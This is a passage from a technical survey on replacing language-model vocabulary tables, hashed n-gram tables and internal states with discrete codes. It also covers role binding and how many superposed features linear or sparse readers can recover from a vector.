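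*ADE* (Adaptive Dictionary Embeddings) builds each token's row as a weighted sum of a few vectors from one shared set. This reduced the vocabulary table of the language model DeBERTa-v3-base from 375 MB to between 8.5 and 9.3 MB. With 100 shared vectors, the vectors take 0.3 MB, and nearly all the rest records which vectors each token uses and their weights. The ADE model scored 98.06% on sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, compared with 97.80% for DeBERTa. It scored 90.64% on sorting news into four topics, compared with 94.50% for DeBERTa.

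These scores are weak evidence of how coding the table affects accuracy, because the coded model also replaced DeBERTa's twelve layers with one. The model needed that layer. Without it, accuracy on news was between 62 and 74%, and adding shared vectors didn't reliably help. The smaller model was also slower, taking 157 to 180 milliseconds per batch instead of 26, because its attention layer processed the parts of each word separately.

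### A fixed code for every token

In all these methods, training decides which tokens have similar codes, so a token's code still carries some information about its meaning. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, removed this information too. The vocabulary had 49,152 tokens, so giving each one a distinct code took at least 16 bits. Bochkov wrote each token's number in binary and repeated the 16 digits 128 times to fill a vector of width 2,048. These vectors stayed fixed during training, and the digits two tokens shared depended only on their positions in the vocabulary list.

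A transformer can still learn from such inputs. When a layer multiplies the input by a learned matrix, the copies of each digit act together, so the result is a sum of up to 16 learned vectors, one for each digit that equals 1. This resembles a row built from shared vectors, except that the code is fixed in advance and the vectors are part of the model's ordinary weights. The input vectors span at most 16 dimensions, but the internal states can span more because later, nonlinear steps can respond to particular combinations of digits.

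Bochkov trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters. During training, each model had to predict 100 billion tokens of educational web pages from the preceding text. One model had an ordinary learned table. The other four had fixed codes: the plain binary code, a version scrambled by a reversible rule, the plain code in a model with one extra layer, and a version rescaled to the typical length of a learned vector at the start of training. Rescaling shortens a plain code with eight ones from a length of 32 to about 0.9.

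| Input | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 57.79 | 66.04 | 72.69 | 47.72 |
| Plain code | 52.40 | 61.53 | 70.51 | 42.75 |
| Scrambled code | 51.44 | 60.73 | 71.16 | 42.29 |
| Plain code, extra layer | 52.85 | 63.47 | 70.46 | 42.85 |
| Rescaled code | 53.34 | 64.39 | 71.49 | 44.52 |

All scores are percentages. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible of four continuations, so guessing gives 25%. ARC-Easy has school science questions, and PIQA has two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage without being given options. All five models scored about 25% on MMLU, a broad exam, which is no better than guessing, so those scores can't be used to compare them.

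The fixed codes work, since all four models score far above chance on HellaSwag and PIQA. But the learned table is better on all four tests, and its lead didn't shrink with training. Its lead over the rescaled code was 4.3 points on HellaSwag and 1.5 points on LAMBADA halfway through training, and 4.5 and 3.2 points at the end. The learned model's halfway score on HellaSwag, 54.24%, was higher than any fixed-code model's final score.

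The smaller number of parameters doesn't fully explain the gap. The extra layer restored about two thirds of the parameters that Bochkov had removed, but that model was still about five points behind on HellaSwag and LAMBADA. It did better than the plain code on ARC-Easy. On LAMBADA, rescaling helped more than the extra layer did, without adding any parameters.

Bochkov trained each of these models only once. The reported margins of error, about half a point for HellaSwag and 0.7 points for LAMBADA, account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. Four different fixed-code models fell behind by similar amounts, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but all four were compared with the same learned model.

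A smaller study, Bochkov's *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026), did repeat the training. It compared models with about half a billion parameters, using three training runs for each kind of input. The models were scored by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. After 17 billion tokens, the average perplexity on new text was 2.44 with a learned table and 2.36 with the plain code. A scrambled code reached 2.39 with slightly less training. Both fixed codes did slightly better than the table, even though removing it cut the parameters by 12.5%. However, runs with the same kind of input differed by 4.5 to 4.8%, more than the 3.3% gap between the learned table and the plain code.

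The small study is good evidence that fixed codes train reliably, but it can't show that they work as well as a table in larger models. Its tokenizer, training text and architecture all differed from those of the large runs, so we don't know whether the table's advantage there came from the models' size, the longer training or something else.

### How much of the model a fixed code replaces

The learned table had 100.7 million parameters, or 5.56% of its model. At 16 bits per parameter, removing it saves 201 MB out of about 3.6 GB. The fixed codes take 0.1 MB, or no storage if the computer derives them from the token numbers. A separate output head of the same size as the table remained dense and trainable, as did the rest of the network. In a model that uses the same matrix for the input table and the output head, dropping the input table would save nothing, because the output head would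 still need the matrix.

The table's share of parameters also tends to fall as models grow. In Bochkov's models, the table was about as large as one and a half layers, at 67 million parameters per layer. Doubling the width would double the table but roughly quadruple each layer.

The large runs show that a model can receive a token as 16 bits and build a useful vector for it in later layers. The information that an ordinary table would hold about the token then has to come from weights that all tokens share, which seems to work moderately less well for a model of this size. These runs don't test whether discrete codes can also replace the internal states, which were dense vectors of 2,048 numbers in all five models.

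### Tables that grow

Enlarged tables have entries for runs of tokens as well as single tokens. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues added a vector for the latest two tokens and another for the latest three to the usual input vector. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion possible pairs, too many for a table with one row each, so they used hashing to assign every pair to one of a few million rows. The hash combines the two token numbers into one large number, divides it by the number of rows and uses the remainder as the row number.

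Unrelated pairs then share rows. To tell them apart, Huang and colleagues split the storage among several tables with slightly different numbers of rows, so two pairs that share a row in one table rarely share one in the others. A pair's row numbers form its compositional code. Unlike the codes of Shu and Nakayama, this code doesn't need to be stored, because the computer calculates it, but the codebooks are enormous.

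The divisor used to compute the remainder matters. When the number of rows was exactly 64 times the vocabulary size, the row depended on the current token and only six bits of the previous token's number, and the improvement in training loss after 50 billion tokens fell from 0.036 to 0.012. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so small differences can matter.

A model with 12.8 million rows in its table, 128 times the usual number, and 400 million other parameters matched the training loss of an ordinary model with one billion parameters. In other experiments, each fourfold increase in the number of rows lowered the loss by about 0.015. The larger table added less than 0.5% to the arithmetic, since a model reads only a few rows per token. For a model with seven billion parameters, of which it uses 1.3 billion per token, the table lowered the loss from 2.305 to 2.229. But the average score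 on five tests rose only from 60.1% to 60.8%, and the table had 26 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as the model.

That comparison gave one side far more parameters than the other. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) made a fairer one in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, using a design called Engram. They started from a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks, called experts. They removed 17 of its 72 selectable experts and used the freed parameters for hashed tables. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion per token and trained on 262 billion tokens.

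| Test | Experts only | Experts and tables |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

The gains in reasoning are surprising for a lookup table. Cheng and colleagues think the tables save the early layers from working out familiar phrases. They cite an experiment in which a language model needed about six layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales" and at first recognized only the country. In their own comparison, the internal states after layer 5 of the model with tables were most similar to those after about layer 12 of the model without them. The tables also seem to leave attention free for the wider context. On a test of finding several items in a long text, the model without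 tables scored 84.2% and the model with them scored 97.0%, although the two had the same loss before long-text training.

However, tables can't replace the rest of the network. In smaller models with a fixed number of parameters, the loss was lowest when tables received 20 to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any one token. When they received about 60%, the model did no better than one without tables.

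Engram retrieves the same rows for a phrase whatever the context, and some of those rows may contain noise from unrelated phrases. The model therefore computes a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, from the dot product of its internal state and a transformed version of the retrieved vector. It multiplies the retrieved information by this gate before adding it to the internal state, so rows that don't fit the context have little effect.

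Large tables add little running time because the row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from its ordinary memory while the earlier layers are still working. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters outside the graphics processor and lost less than 3% of the speed.

Released models now use this design. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model with 125 billion parameters and another 51 billion in hashed tables. In the team's experiments, larger tables kept lowering the loss, but scores on practical tests levelled off, so a lower loss alone is a weak reason to keep enlarging a table.

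These results are compatible with Bochkov's. A token's identity takes only 16 bits, and the layers can compute much of what they need from it. Recognizing a phrase and retrieving what goes with it takes more storage and several layers of computation, so a table of phrases can be worth its size even where a table of tokens is almost unnecessary.

### Short codes for enlarged tables

Storage is a more serious problem for enlarged tables than for vocabulary tables. In the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the hashed tables have 768 million rows and take 203 GB, 40% of the stored model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, found that setting these tables to zero lowered the PopQA score by 36.8 points, to about 30% of its original value. The answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. This shows that the trained model keeps facts in the tables, though it may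 not have needed tables to learn them. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, moving parameters from experts to tables barely changed the PopQA score.

Chen and colleagues then compressed the tables with a sequence of codes. The first code approximates each row using about one bit per number, and the next two add finer corrections, as in the code for points on a circle. The original tables used 8.25 bits per number.

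| Codes used | Bits per number | Size of tables | Change in PopQA score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.06 | 26 GB | −3.87 |
| Two | 2.13 | 52 GB | −0.89 |
| Three | 3.19 | 78 GB | −0.15 |

The shortest code reduced accuracy by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular quarter. Storing the most frequently used rows more precisely, a common way to limit such losses, worked worse here than giving the extra precision to rows chosen at random. Frequent phrases are mostly function words, and the model gives them small gates, so errors in their rows have little effect. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 for "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 for the three pieces of the novel's title.

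The gate can be computed accurately from the first code alone. Chen and colleagues therefore read that code for every lookup and fetched further codes only where the gate showed that precision mattered. Reading an average of 1.5 bits per number lowered the PopQA score by about one point, and reading 2.1 bits lowered it by 0.2 points. The extra codes still have to be stored, but they can stay off the graphics processors, and the tables now take an eighth of the space there.

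The codes for these tables are much longer than those for vocabulary tables. A 128-bit code for a row of 2,048 numbers uses a sixteenth of a bit per number, and the codes for XLM-R use about 0.6. One reason may be that rows about obscure people and books have less in common than rows for "dog" and "dogs". Chen and colleagues also cite a design that, from the start of training, shares parts among the entries for runs of different lengths. It matched Engram's loss with 20 to 27% fewer parameters in its tables, a much smaller reduction than the seventyfold one possible for a vocabulary table.

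## Can discrete codes replace internal states?

Internal states are harder to replace than the vocabulary table because a model computes new ones for every text. Each state depends on all the tokens before it, and every layer adds to it, so its code would have to change from layer to layer.

The tokens of a text already form a short code for a model's internal states, because they determine all of them. At 17 bits per token, 1,000 tokens encode all the states at every layer in 17,000 bits. A single dense state of width 4,096 takes almost four times as many, at 16 bits per number. But recovering the states from the tokens requires running the whole model, and a useful code also has to be easy to decode or compute with.

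In *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, De Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) split language models in two and trained small networks to compress the states passed between the parts. Some of these networks shrank the states about a hundredfold without hurting the model's perplexity. States from deeper layers were harder to compress, even though they can't contain more information about the text than earlier ones do. The same information takes a more complicated form in deeper layers, and the compressing network gets worse at predicting it.

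### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, added codebooks to every layer of trained transformers. When an attention head or MLP produces a vector, their method compares it with every vector in a codebook by cosine similarity and replaces it with the sum of the most similar ones, called the active codes. The sum is unweighted, so it depends only on which codes are active.

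Like the choice of codes for table rows, this choice provides no useful gradient, so the researchers used a straight-through estimator, which skips the choice when computing gradients. Only the active codes receive a gradient, and the earlier layers receive the gradient as if the codebook were not there. The researchers then continued training on next-token prediction, with a second loss term that kept the codes close to the vectors they replaced. The results were much worse when they trained only the codebooks and left the model unchanged.

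The first test used artificial data from a machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. A four-layer transformer of width 128 had to predict the sequence of states, written as two-digit numbers.

| Codebooks placed on | Codes per codebook | Active codes | Next-token accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention heads | 2,000 | 1 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
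| Heads and MLPs | 10,000 | 1 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Heads and MLPs | 2,000 | 4 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Heads and MLPs | 20,000 | 16 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Heads and MLPs | 20,000 | 128 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

With codebooks on both attention heads and MLPs, the model needed many active codes to match the original model, so its codes were no longer very short. Choosing 128 codes out of 20,000 takes about 1,100 bits, more than half of the 2,048 bits needed to store 128 numbers at 16 bits each.

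Much of the damage did not show up in next-token accuracy, which fell by only about one point with one active code, while the share of valid transitions fell by a third. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports a similar effect in Llama-3.2-3B when its internal values were coarsely rounded. Keeping ten attention heads at 8 bits improved perplexity only from 8.84 to 8.83, but raised the score on a retrieval test from 0.419 to 0.438.

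The codes in the artificial task were easy to interpret. Many were active for one state of the machine, and they identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues swapped the MLP codes for those of another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to what follows that state.

Codebooks reduced accuracy more in real language models. Without codebooks, a model with 410 million parameters and 24 layers correctly predicted 50.52% of tokens in Wikipedia articles. With eight active codes per attention head, it predicted 46.68%, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters (46.75%). With 64 active codes, accuracy was 48.44%. When the codebooks were on the MLPs instead of the heads, accuracy was 42.47% with 100 active codes, and 48.46% when the researchers divided each MLP's output into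 16 groups with separate codebooks.

These codes could also steer what the model wrote. The researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of a text and seemed to represent its topic, then switched them on while the model wrote. Adding one topic code in each of the relevant heads raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 47.5%. Replacing all eight active codes in those heads with copies of the topic code raised it to 95%. For video games, the share rose from 2.5% to 55% with one code added and to 75% with all eight replaced. The researchers tested only topics, not other properties such as style or logic.

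However, the codebooks replaced only what each layer adds to the internal state, which remained a dense sum. In the artificial task, this sum has a short code, because a list of the token and all the choices that produced its final state takes fewer than 300 bits with one active code in each of 20 codebooks. But the next layer still computes with the dense sum, not the list. *CodeUnlearn* (2024) applied a single codebook to the state itself, after the attention output was added. Performance dropped sharply with only one active code, so the method used several.

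### Codes that become dense vectors again

The largest language model with learned codes for its internal states has 8.9 billion parameters. The model, described in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (The Intern-NCP Team, 2026), averages the states of every four tokens into one "concept" vector of width 4,096, splits this vector into 32 segments, and fits a codebook of 128 entries to each segment. A separate module predicts the next concept, and the model adds the prediction to the dense states of the tokens that follow.

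After training on 5.73 trillion tokens, the model scored 2.45 points higher on average than OLMo-3-7B, the ordinary model it was based on. It reached OLMo-3-7B's final loss with 51.3% of the tokens, but it also had more parameters. In a shorter comparison, an ordinary model of the same size had a slightly lower loss but needed more computation.

This model's predictions are not short codes either. The module takes a weighted average of all the entries in each codebook so that gradients can pass through. Each of the 32 codebooks has 128 weights that must add up to 1, which leaves 4,064 numbers free to vary, almost as many as the 4,096 in a dense vector.

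An earlier version of the design allows a more direct comparison of codes with dense vectors. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, compared it with ContextLM, which also summarizes groups of tokens but has no codebooks. In models based on the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, the version with codebooks did better on text like its training data, with a perplexity of 14.40 against 14.60, but ContextLM did better on average over four sets of text, with 25.93 against 26.38. Most of the gain over ordinary models may therefore come from summarizing groups of tokens rather than from the codes.

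Other designs use codes in place of text. In *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite long texts as shorter sequences of learned codes. The model in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) reasons in codes from a list of 10,000. Each code stands for a vector of 896 numbers, which a learned matrix converts to the model's width of 4,096. In *Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026), a code for each stretch of text selects a vector that the model adds to its dense states at one layer. These codes can shorten a text or guide a model, but the models' layers still compute with dense vectors.

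Codes come closer to replacing dense vectors for storing keys and values, which a language model keeps for every earlier token so that attention can reuse them. In *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression*, Cheong, Son and Yoo (2026) reduced them from 16 bits per number to about 1.25. An error in one coordinate of a key changes the key's dot product with a query by the error times the query's value in that coordinate, so the researchers gave more weight to coordinates where queries are usually large. They also put correlated coordinates into the same codebook so that it could exploit the correlation.

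Llama-3.1-8B's average score on six tests fell from 63.9 to 59.2, and a 14-billion-parameter model's average on reasoning tasks fell from 58.2 to 55.7. Some losses were much larger. A 4-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 74.4% to 56.7%. The model still has to turn the codes back into dense keys and values before using them in attention. *VQKV* (2026) does this by adding up codebook entries, as Shu and Nakayama did for table rows.

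In image models, the later layers can receive only a code. In *LooC* (2026), Li, Wong and Han turned images into grids of vectors, cut each vector into pieces of four numbers, and replaced each piece with the closest of 32 shared codebook vectors. They then trained a decoder to rebuild the images from the result. On small photographs, the rebuilt images scored 0.98 for structural similarity to the originals (1 is perfect). The best earlier method with one code per vector scored 0.90, using 1,024 codebook vectors of 128 numbers each.

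The new codebook is 1,024 times smaller, but the codes are longer. A vector of 128 numbers has 32 pieces, and choosing one of 32 entries for each piece takes 160 bits, compared with 10 bits for one choice out of 1,024. LooC also codes extra vectors between the grid points, which increases the total number of bits. Codes replace the dense state here, but only at one point in the network, and the decoder immediately looks up their vectors and computes with those.

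### Looking up results instead of computing them

A few systems skip some of the dense arithmetic. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) splits the inputs to a language model's matrices into pairs of numbers and replaces each pair with one of 64 codes. Suppose an input pair is (6, 3) and the nearest codebook entry is (6, 2). For the weights (1, 3), the chip looks up the stored result, 6×1 + 2×3 = 12, instead of computing the exact answer, 6×1 + 3×3 = 15. Such tables would take 16 times as much space as the weights, so the researchers coded the weights as well.

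Coding the inputs lowered Qwen 3 1.7B's score on the MMLU-Pro exam from 33.1 to 31.8, and the full method lowered it to 30.8. The coded inputs take three bits per number, far more than the codes for a vocabulary table. After each matrix multiplication, the chip converts the results back to 32-bit numbers, and attention uses those.

*TRACE* (Qazi, Iosifidis and Zhang, 2026) uses table lookups to replace a longer series of steps in image and video models that run on several devices. Each device handles some of the tokens (here, patches of an image) and needs the keys and values of tokens on the other devices. After attention, the sending device codes each token's state as a single codebook entry and transmits only the entry's number. The steps from there to the next attention operation use only that token's state, so the keys and values for each entry can be computed in advance. The receiving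 device looks them up instead of running the MLP or multiplying by any matrices. *Distributed Inference of Mixers via Pipelined Lookup-table Encoding* (2026) uses similar tables to replace a whole sublayer.

The earlier system *ASTRA* (2025) sends 10 bits per token, and the receiver turns this code into a vector and computes the keys and values from it. Qazi and colleagues' system was up to 1.27 times as fast as the best earlier system of this kind, and its accuracy stayed close to that of the uncoded models. They leave language models that generate text to future work.

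The lookup does not extend to attention, which combines information from many tokens. With 1,024 possible codes per token, a table for every combination of two tokens would need about a million entries, and one for three tokens over a billion. The devices therefore compute attention with dense vectors. None of these systems runs a whole language model on codes alone.

### Binding parts to roles

Summing codes also loses the information about which parts belong together, as happened with the compositional code for coloured shapes. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck sitting on a capybara, which has the same sum as a capybara sitting on a duck. To avoid this, a code must bind each part to its role.

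In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed binding with tensor products. The tensor product of two vectors is a table of all the products of their entries. Let "duck" be (1, 0), "capybara" (0, 1), "top" (0.6, 0.8) and "bottom" (0.8, −0.6). The duck bound to "top" plus the capybara bound to "bottom" gives a table with two rows:

(0.6, 0.8)
(0.8, −0.6)

To find out what is on top, we take the dot product of each row with "top". The first row gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the second gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the answer is (1, 0), the duck. Swapping the animals swaps the rows. This unbinding is exact as long as the roles are perpendicular and have length 1. But when parts and roles have width 4,096, the table has nearly 17 million entries, and binding it to another role of that width multiplies its size by 4,096.

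Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the 1990s, keep the width fixed. They combine a role r and a part f by circular convolution, in which entry j of the result is

the sum of rᵢ f₍ⱼ₋ᵢ₎ over all positions i

and positions that run off one end continue at the other. The simplest roles just shift the part. The role (0, 1, 0) moves every entry one place to the right, so it turns (2, 5, 1) into (1, 2, 5). The role (0, 0, 1) moves entries two places, turning (3, 0, 4) into (0, 4, 3). The sum of the two pairs is (1, 6, 8).

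To recover the first part, we shift the sum one place to the left, which gives (6, 8, 1). This is the correct part, (2, 5, 1), plus an error of (4, 3, 0), which is the second part shifted. With so few dimensions, the error is about as large as the correct part. In a wide vector with random roles, the error points in a nearly random direction, so comparing the result with a list of known parts can still identify the right one.

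Suppose the sum contains p pairs, the parts are random directions of length 1, and the roles are random but leave lengths unchanged. The dot product of the recovered vector with the correct part is then 1 on average, with a typical error of

√((p − 1)/d)

Each added pair raises the variance of this error by 1/d. At a width of 4,096, the error's standard deviation is about 0.05 for ten pairs and 0.16 for 100. If the list has 100,000 parts, the highest-scoring wrong part scores about 0.2 with ten pairs, which is easy to tell from the correct part's score of about 1. With 100 pairs it scores about 0.7, and mistakes begin to occur. Plate's own random roles change vector lengths slightly, which adds some noise.

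### Duplicate and hidden features

Circular convolution with a fixed role is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas study a more general form, in which the vector for an ordered pair (x, y) is

Ax + By

with two different matrices A and B. Attention does something similar, since each head multiplies information from other tokens by learned matrices before adding it to the state. The match isn't exact, because one head can pass on only a small part of a vector, and different heads may write in similar directions.

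If models bind information this way, a sparse autoencoder could find the same concept twice. Suppose a layer adds Ay to the state x, where y comes from the previous token, and both x and y are sparse sums of the same m feature directions. If A is a random matrix that preserves lengths, the autoencoder will probably find 2m directions, vᵢ and Avᵢ for each concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo" features. Counting each direction as a concept would then give twice the right number, although "this word is toxic" and "the previous word was toxic" can also count as two features.

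Echoes could also mislead attempts to steer a model. Let v be the direction for toxic language. A probe trained on a neutral word at the end of a prompt might find Av, which indicates that the previous word was toxic. Subtracting Av could have little effect if the next word depends more on v. Several studies have found that the best direction for predicting a model's behavior differs from the best one for changing it, but it is not known whether echoes cause this difference.

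Binding could hide other information completely. A model might mark "duck" and "top" with one arbitrary tag, and "capybara" and "bottom" with another. In the next text, the first tag might link a person to a city. A search for directions with a stable meaning would miss these tags, because a tag only shows which items go together and has no meaning of its own.

Some information can be read only by comparing vectors. For example, in a middle layer of BERT, the relative positions of two words' vectors show how far apart the words are in the sentence's grammatical tree. A sparse autoencoder that processes one vector at a time can't measure that distance.

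## How many features can be read from a vector?

The number of features that can be read from a vector depends on the method used to read them. An algorithm can search for the combination of features that best explains the vector. A neuron can only take one dot product and apply a cut-off, and a linear readout takes only the dot product. The search algorithm may perfectly decode a vector that a neuron or a linear readout can't read.

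### Two features in one number

In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, two on-off features share the single number x = z₁ − z₂. Suppose each is present with probability p. A reader that estimates z₁ as ReLU(x) and z₂ as ReLU(−x) errs only when both are present, so the average squared error for each feature is p². The variance of an on-off feature is p(1 − p), so the reader explains a share of it equal to

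1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 89% when p is 10%, 99% when p is 1%, and 99.9% when p is 0.1%.

A linear reader's best estimate of z₁ is p + x/2. When p is 1%, this gives 0.51 if only the first feature is present, 0.01 if neither is, and −0.49 if only the second is. A steeper line would do better in the first case and worse in the last. The squared correlation between x and z₁ is 1/2 for every p, so a linear reader can explain only half of the variance in z₁, however rare the features are. A low score for a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing from a vector.

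### Searching for the sparsest explanation

With more features, a reader can look for the simplest list of feature values that produces the vector. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, with the values 1, 0.4 and 0, every list of the form (1 + t, 0.4 + t, t) produces the same vector. If no value can be negative, the list with the smallest total has t = 0, which gives the correct values.

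This kind of search, called sparse optimization, belongs to compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse lists from few measurements. Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others proved in 2006 that it can recover any list of n values with at most k nonzero entries from a vector whose width is of order

k log(n/k)

Two lists with k active features each differ in at most 2k places, so they produce different vectors unless some combination of those 2k directions adds up to zero. For random directions, the chance that a given group of 2k nearly cancels in this way falls exponentially with the width. The logarithm of the number of groups is of order k log(n/k), so a width of that order is enough to make it unlikely that any group nearly cancels. The full proof uses the stronger property that the map from lists to vectors roughly preserves the Euclidean length of every list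 with 2k nonzero entries. This also ensures that, among the lists that produce a given vector, the one with the smallest total size is the right one.

### One linear map for every input

Garg and colleagues asked what happens if the reader must be linear. Each feature has one direction aᵢ and one probe bᵢ, and the values lie between −1 and 1. For every possible input with at most k active features, every reading must be within ε of the true value. They proved that the width must be at least of order

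(k²/log k) log(n/k)

and that a width of order k² log n is enough. The constants depend on ε, and the lower bound requires n to be larger than 5k³/ε². The number of features can still grow exponentially with the width, but the cost of having more of them active at once is almost quadratic instead of linear.

The proof that k² log n is enough assigns each feature a random direction and uses that same direction as the feature's probe. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can add at most k · ε/k = ε to any reading. Random directions achieve this at a width of 4k² ln n/ε². At a width of 4,096 and ε = 1/2, this construction covers nearly nine million features if at most four are active, but fewer than two if 20 are active.

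The lower bound is harder to prove, because the probes may differ from the directions:

1. Put all the products bᵢ · aⱼ in an n-by-n table. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each feature has to be readable when it is the only one present.
2. By Alon's theorem, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is below the bound, every group of n/(4k + 1) features therefore contains an interfering pair, in which one feature's probe has a product larger than ε/k with the other's direction.
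3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, implies that there are then so many interfering pairs that some probe picks up at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those 2k products have the same sign. When these k features are active together, their interference adds up to more than ε, so the reading is wrong.

Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't avoid this limit if the reader must decide, for every input, whether each feature is present. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if its output separates the inputs with a feature from those without it, a threshold on the dot product does too. Garg and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order for such thresholds. In the two-feature example, the ReLU improved only the estimated values. The line p + x/2 with a threshold of 0.25 detects a rare feature as reliably as the ReLU does.

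### Directions can overlap if the probes don't

The table in the proof contains products of probes with directions, not of directions with each other. The directions themselves can be almost parallel. Garg and colleagues construct an example from nearly perpendicular vectors c₁ to cₙ and two further vectors, a* and b*, that are nearly perpendicular to all of them and to each other:

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa*, bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*

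With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and so do any two probes. A feature's direction and its probe have a similarity of only 0.1. Yet bᵢ · aᵢ is close to 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ is close to 0, because the large shared parts a* and b* cancel out of the products. The width needed is only a constant factor larger than with λ = 0.

Such arrangements require long vectors. If all directions and probes have length 1 and the readings are accurate, each probe must nearly match its feature's direction, and different features must have nearly perpendicular directions. Without a limit on length, the overlaps between directions don't determine how well linear probes can separate the features. The same construction explains why a sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder vectors for one latent can differ without either being wrong.

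### A million features, 100 of them active

The theorems of Garg and colleagues cover every input, including the worst cases. To see how a typical input behaves, suppose a model has a million features, each with a random unit vector as its direction, and 100 of them are present with value 1. We take the dot product of the representation with each feature's direction and report the feature as present if the result exceeds one half.

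The overlap of two random directions has mean zero and variance 1/d. An absent feature's reading is the sum of 100 overlaps, so its standard deviation is √(100/d). At a width of 4,096, this noise is 0.156, and the threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero. A normal variable exceeds that with probability 0.00069, which gives about 690 false positives among the absent features, or about seven for every feature present. At a width of 16,384, the noise is 0.078 and the threshold is 6.4 standard deviations above zero, so a false positive occurs in about one input in 13,000. The normal distribution is a good approximation here. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) shows that for directions with Gaussian coordinates, it is exact for absent features once the length of the vector is known.

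One half is also a poor threshold when absent features are so much more common than present ones. At a width of 4,096, raising the threshold to 0.75 cuts false positives from 690 to about one but misses about five of the 100 features present.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turned this kind of calculation into a theorem. If the active features are fixed without regard to the random directions, then a width of

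(2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

keeps all n readings within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 100 active features out of a million, an error of one half and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 15,300. The width grows in proportion to k, not k².

### Typical inputs and the worst input

This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Garg and colleagues, because in their theorem someone can choose the active features after seeing the directions. At a width of 4,096, that person could pick an absent feature and activate the 100 others that overlap with it most. Each overlap would be about 0.06, so the absent feature would read about 6.2, while a fully present feature normally reads 1. Even at a width of 16,384, it would read about 3.1. There are roughly 10^442 ways to choose 100 features from a million, so a reader that succeeds on nearly all of them can still fail on a huge number.

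Ivanitskiy and colleagues place 50 directions in 25 dimensions so that every overlap between two directions is 1/7 or −1/7. With k active features, the reading for an absent feature can be as high as k/7, and the reading for a present one as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7. With three active features, these limits are 3/7 and 5/7, so a threshold between them always works. With four, both limits are 4/7, so no threshold works in every case. Some larger sets can still be read, and in one that they illustrate, a threshold of 6/7 correctly identifies six active features because their interference partly cancels. More generally, they prove that a ReLU reader can handle about √d active features in the worst case, but up to the order of d/log n when the active features are random.

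The table compares the widths needed for a million features. The first three rows use formulas that Li and colleagues derive or cite for random directions. These formulas become exact only for very large numbers of features, so those widths are approximate. The last row uses the construction of Garg and colleagues.

| Reader | Inputs | Width, 20 active | Width, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization | Typical | 430 | 1,800 |
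| Dot products, best threshold | Typical | 1,200 | 6,900 |
| Dot products, threshold of one half | Typical | 2,200 | 11,000 |
| Dot products, threshold of one half | All | 88,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the bottom right corner, the construction would need 2.2 million dimensions, more than giving each feature its own dimension would take. At a width of 4,096, any of these readers works for 20 active features on typical inputs, but only sparse optimization works for 100.

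Real inputs are neither random nor chosen by an adversary. Interference between features that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", can be useful. But Vompa points out that the same interference can be a problem for unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July".

### Better readers for real models

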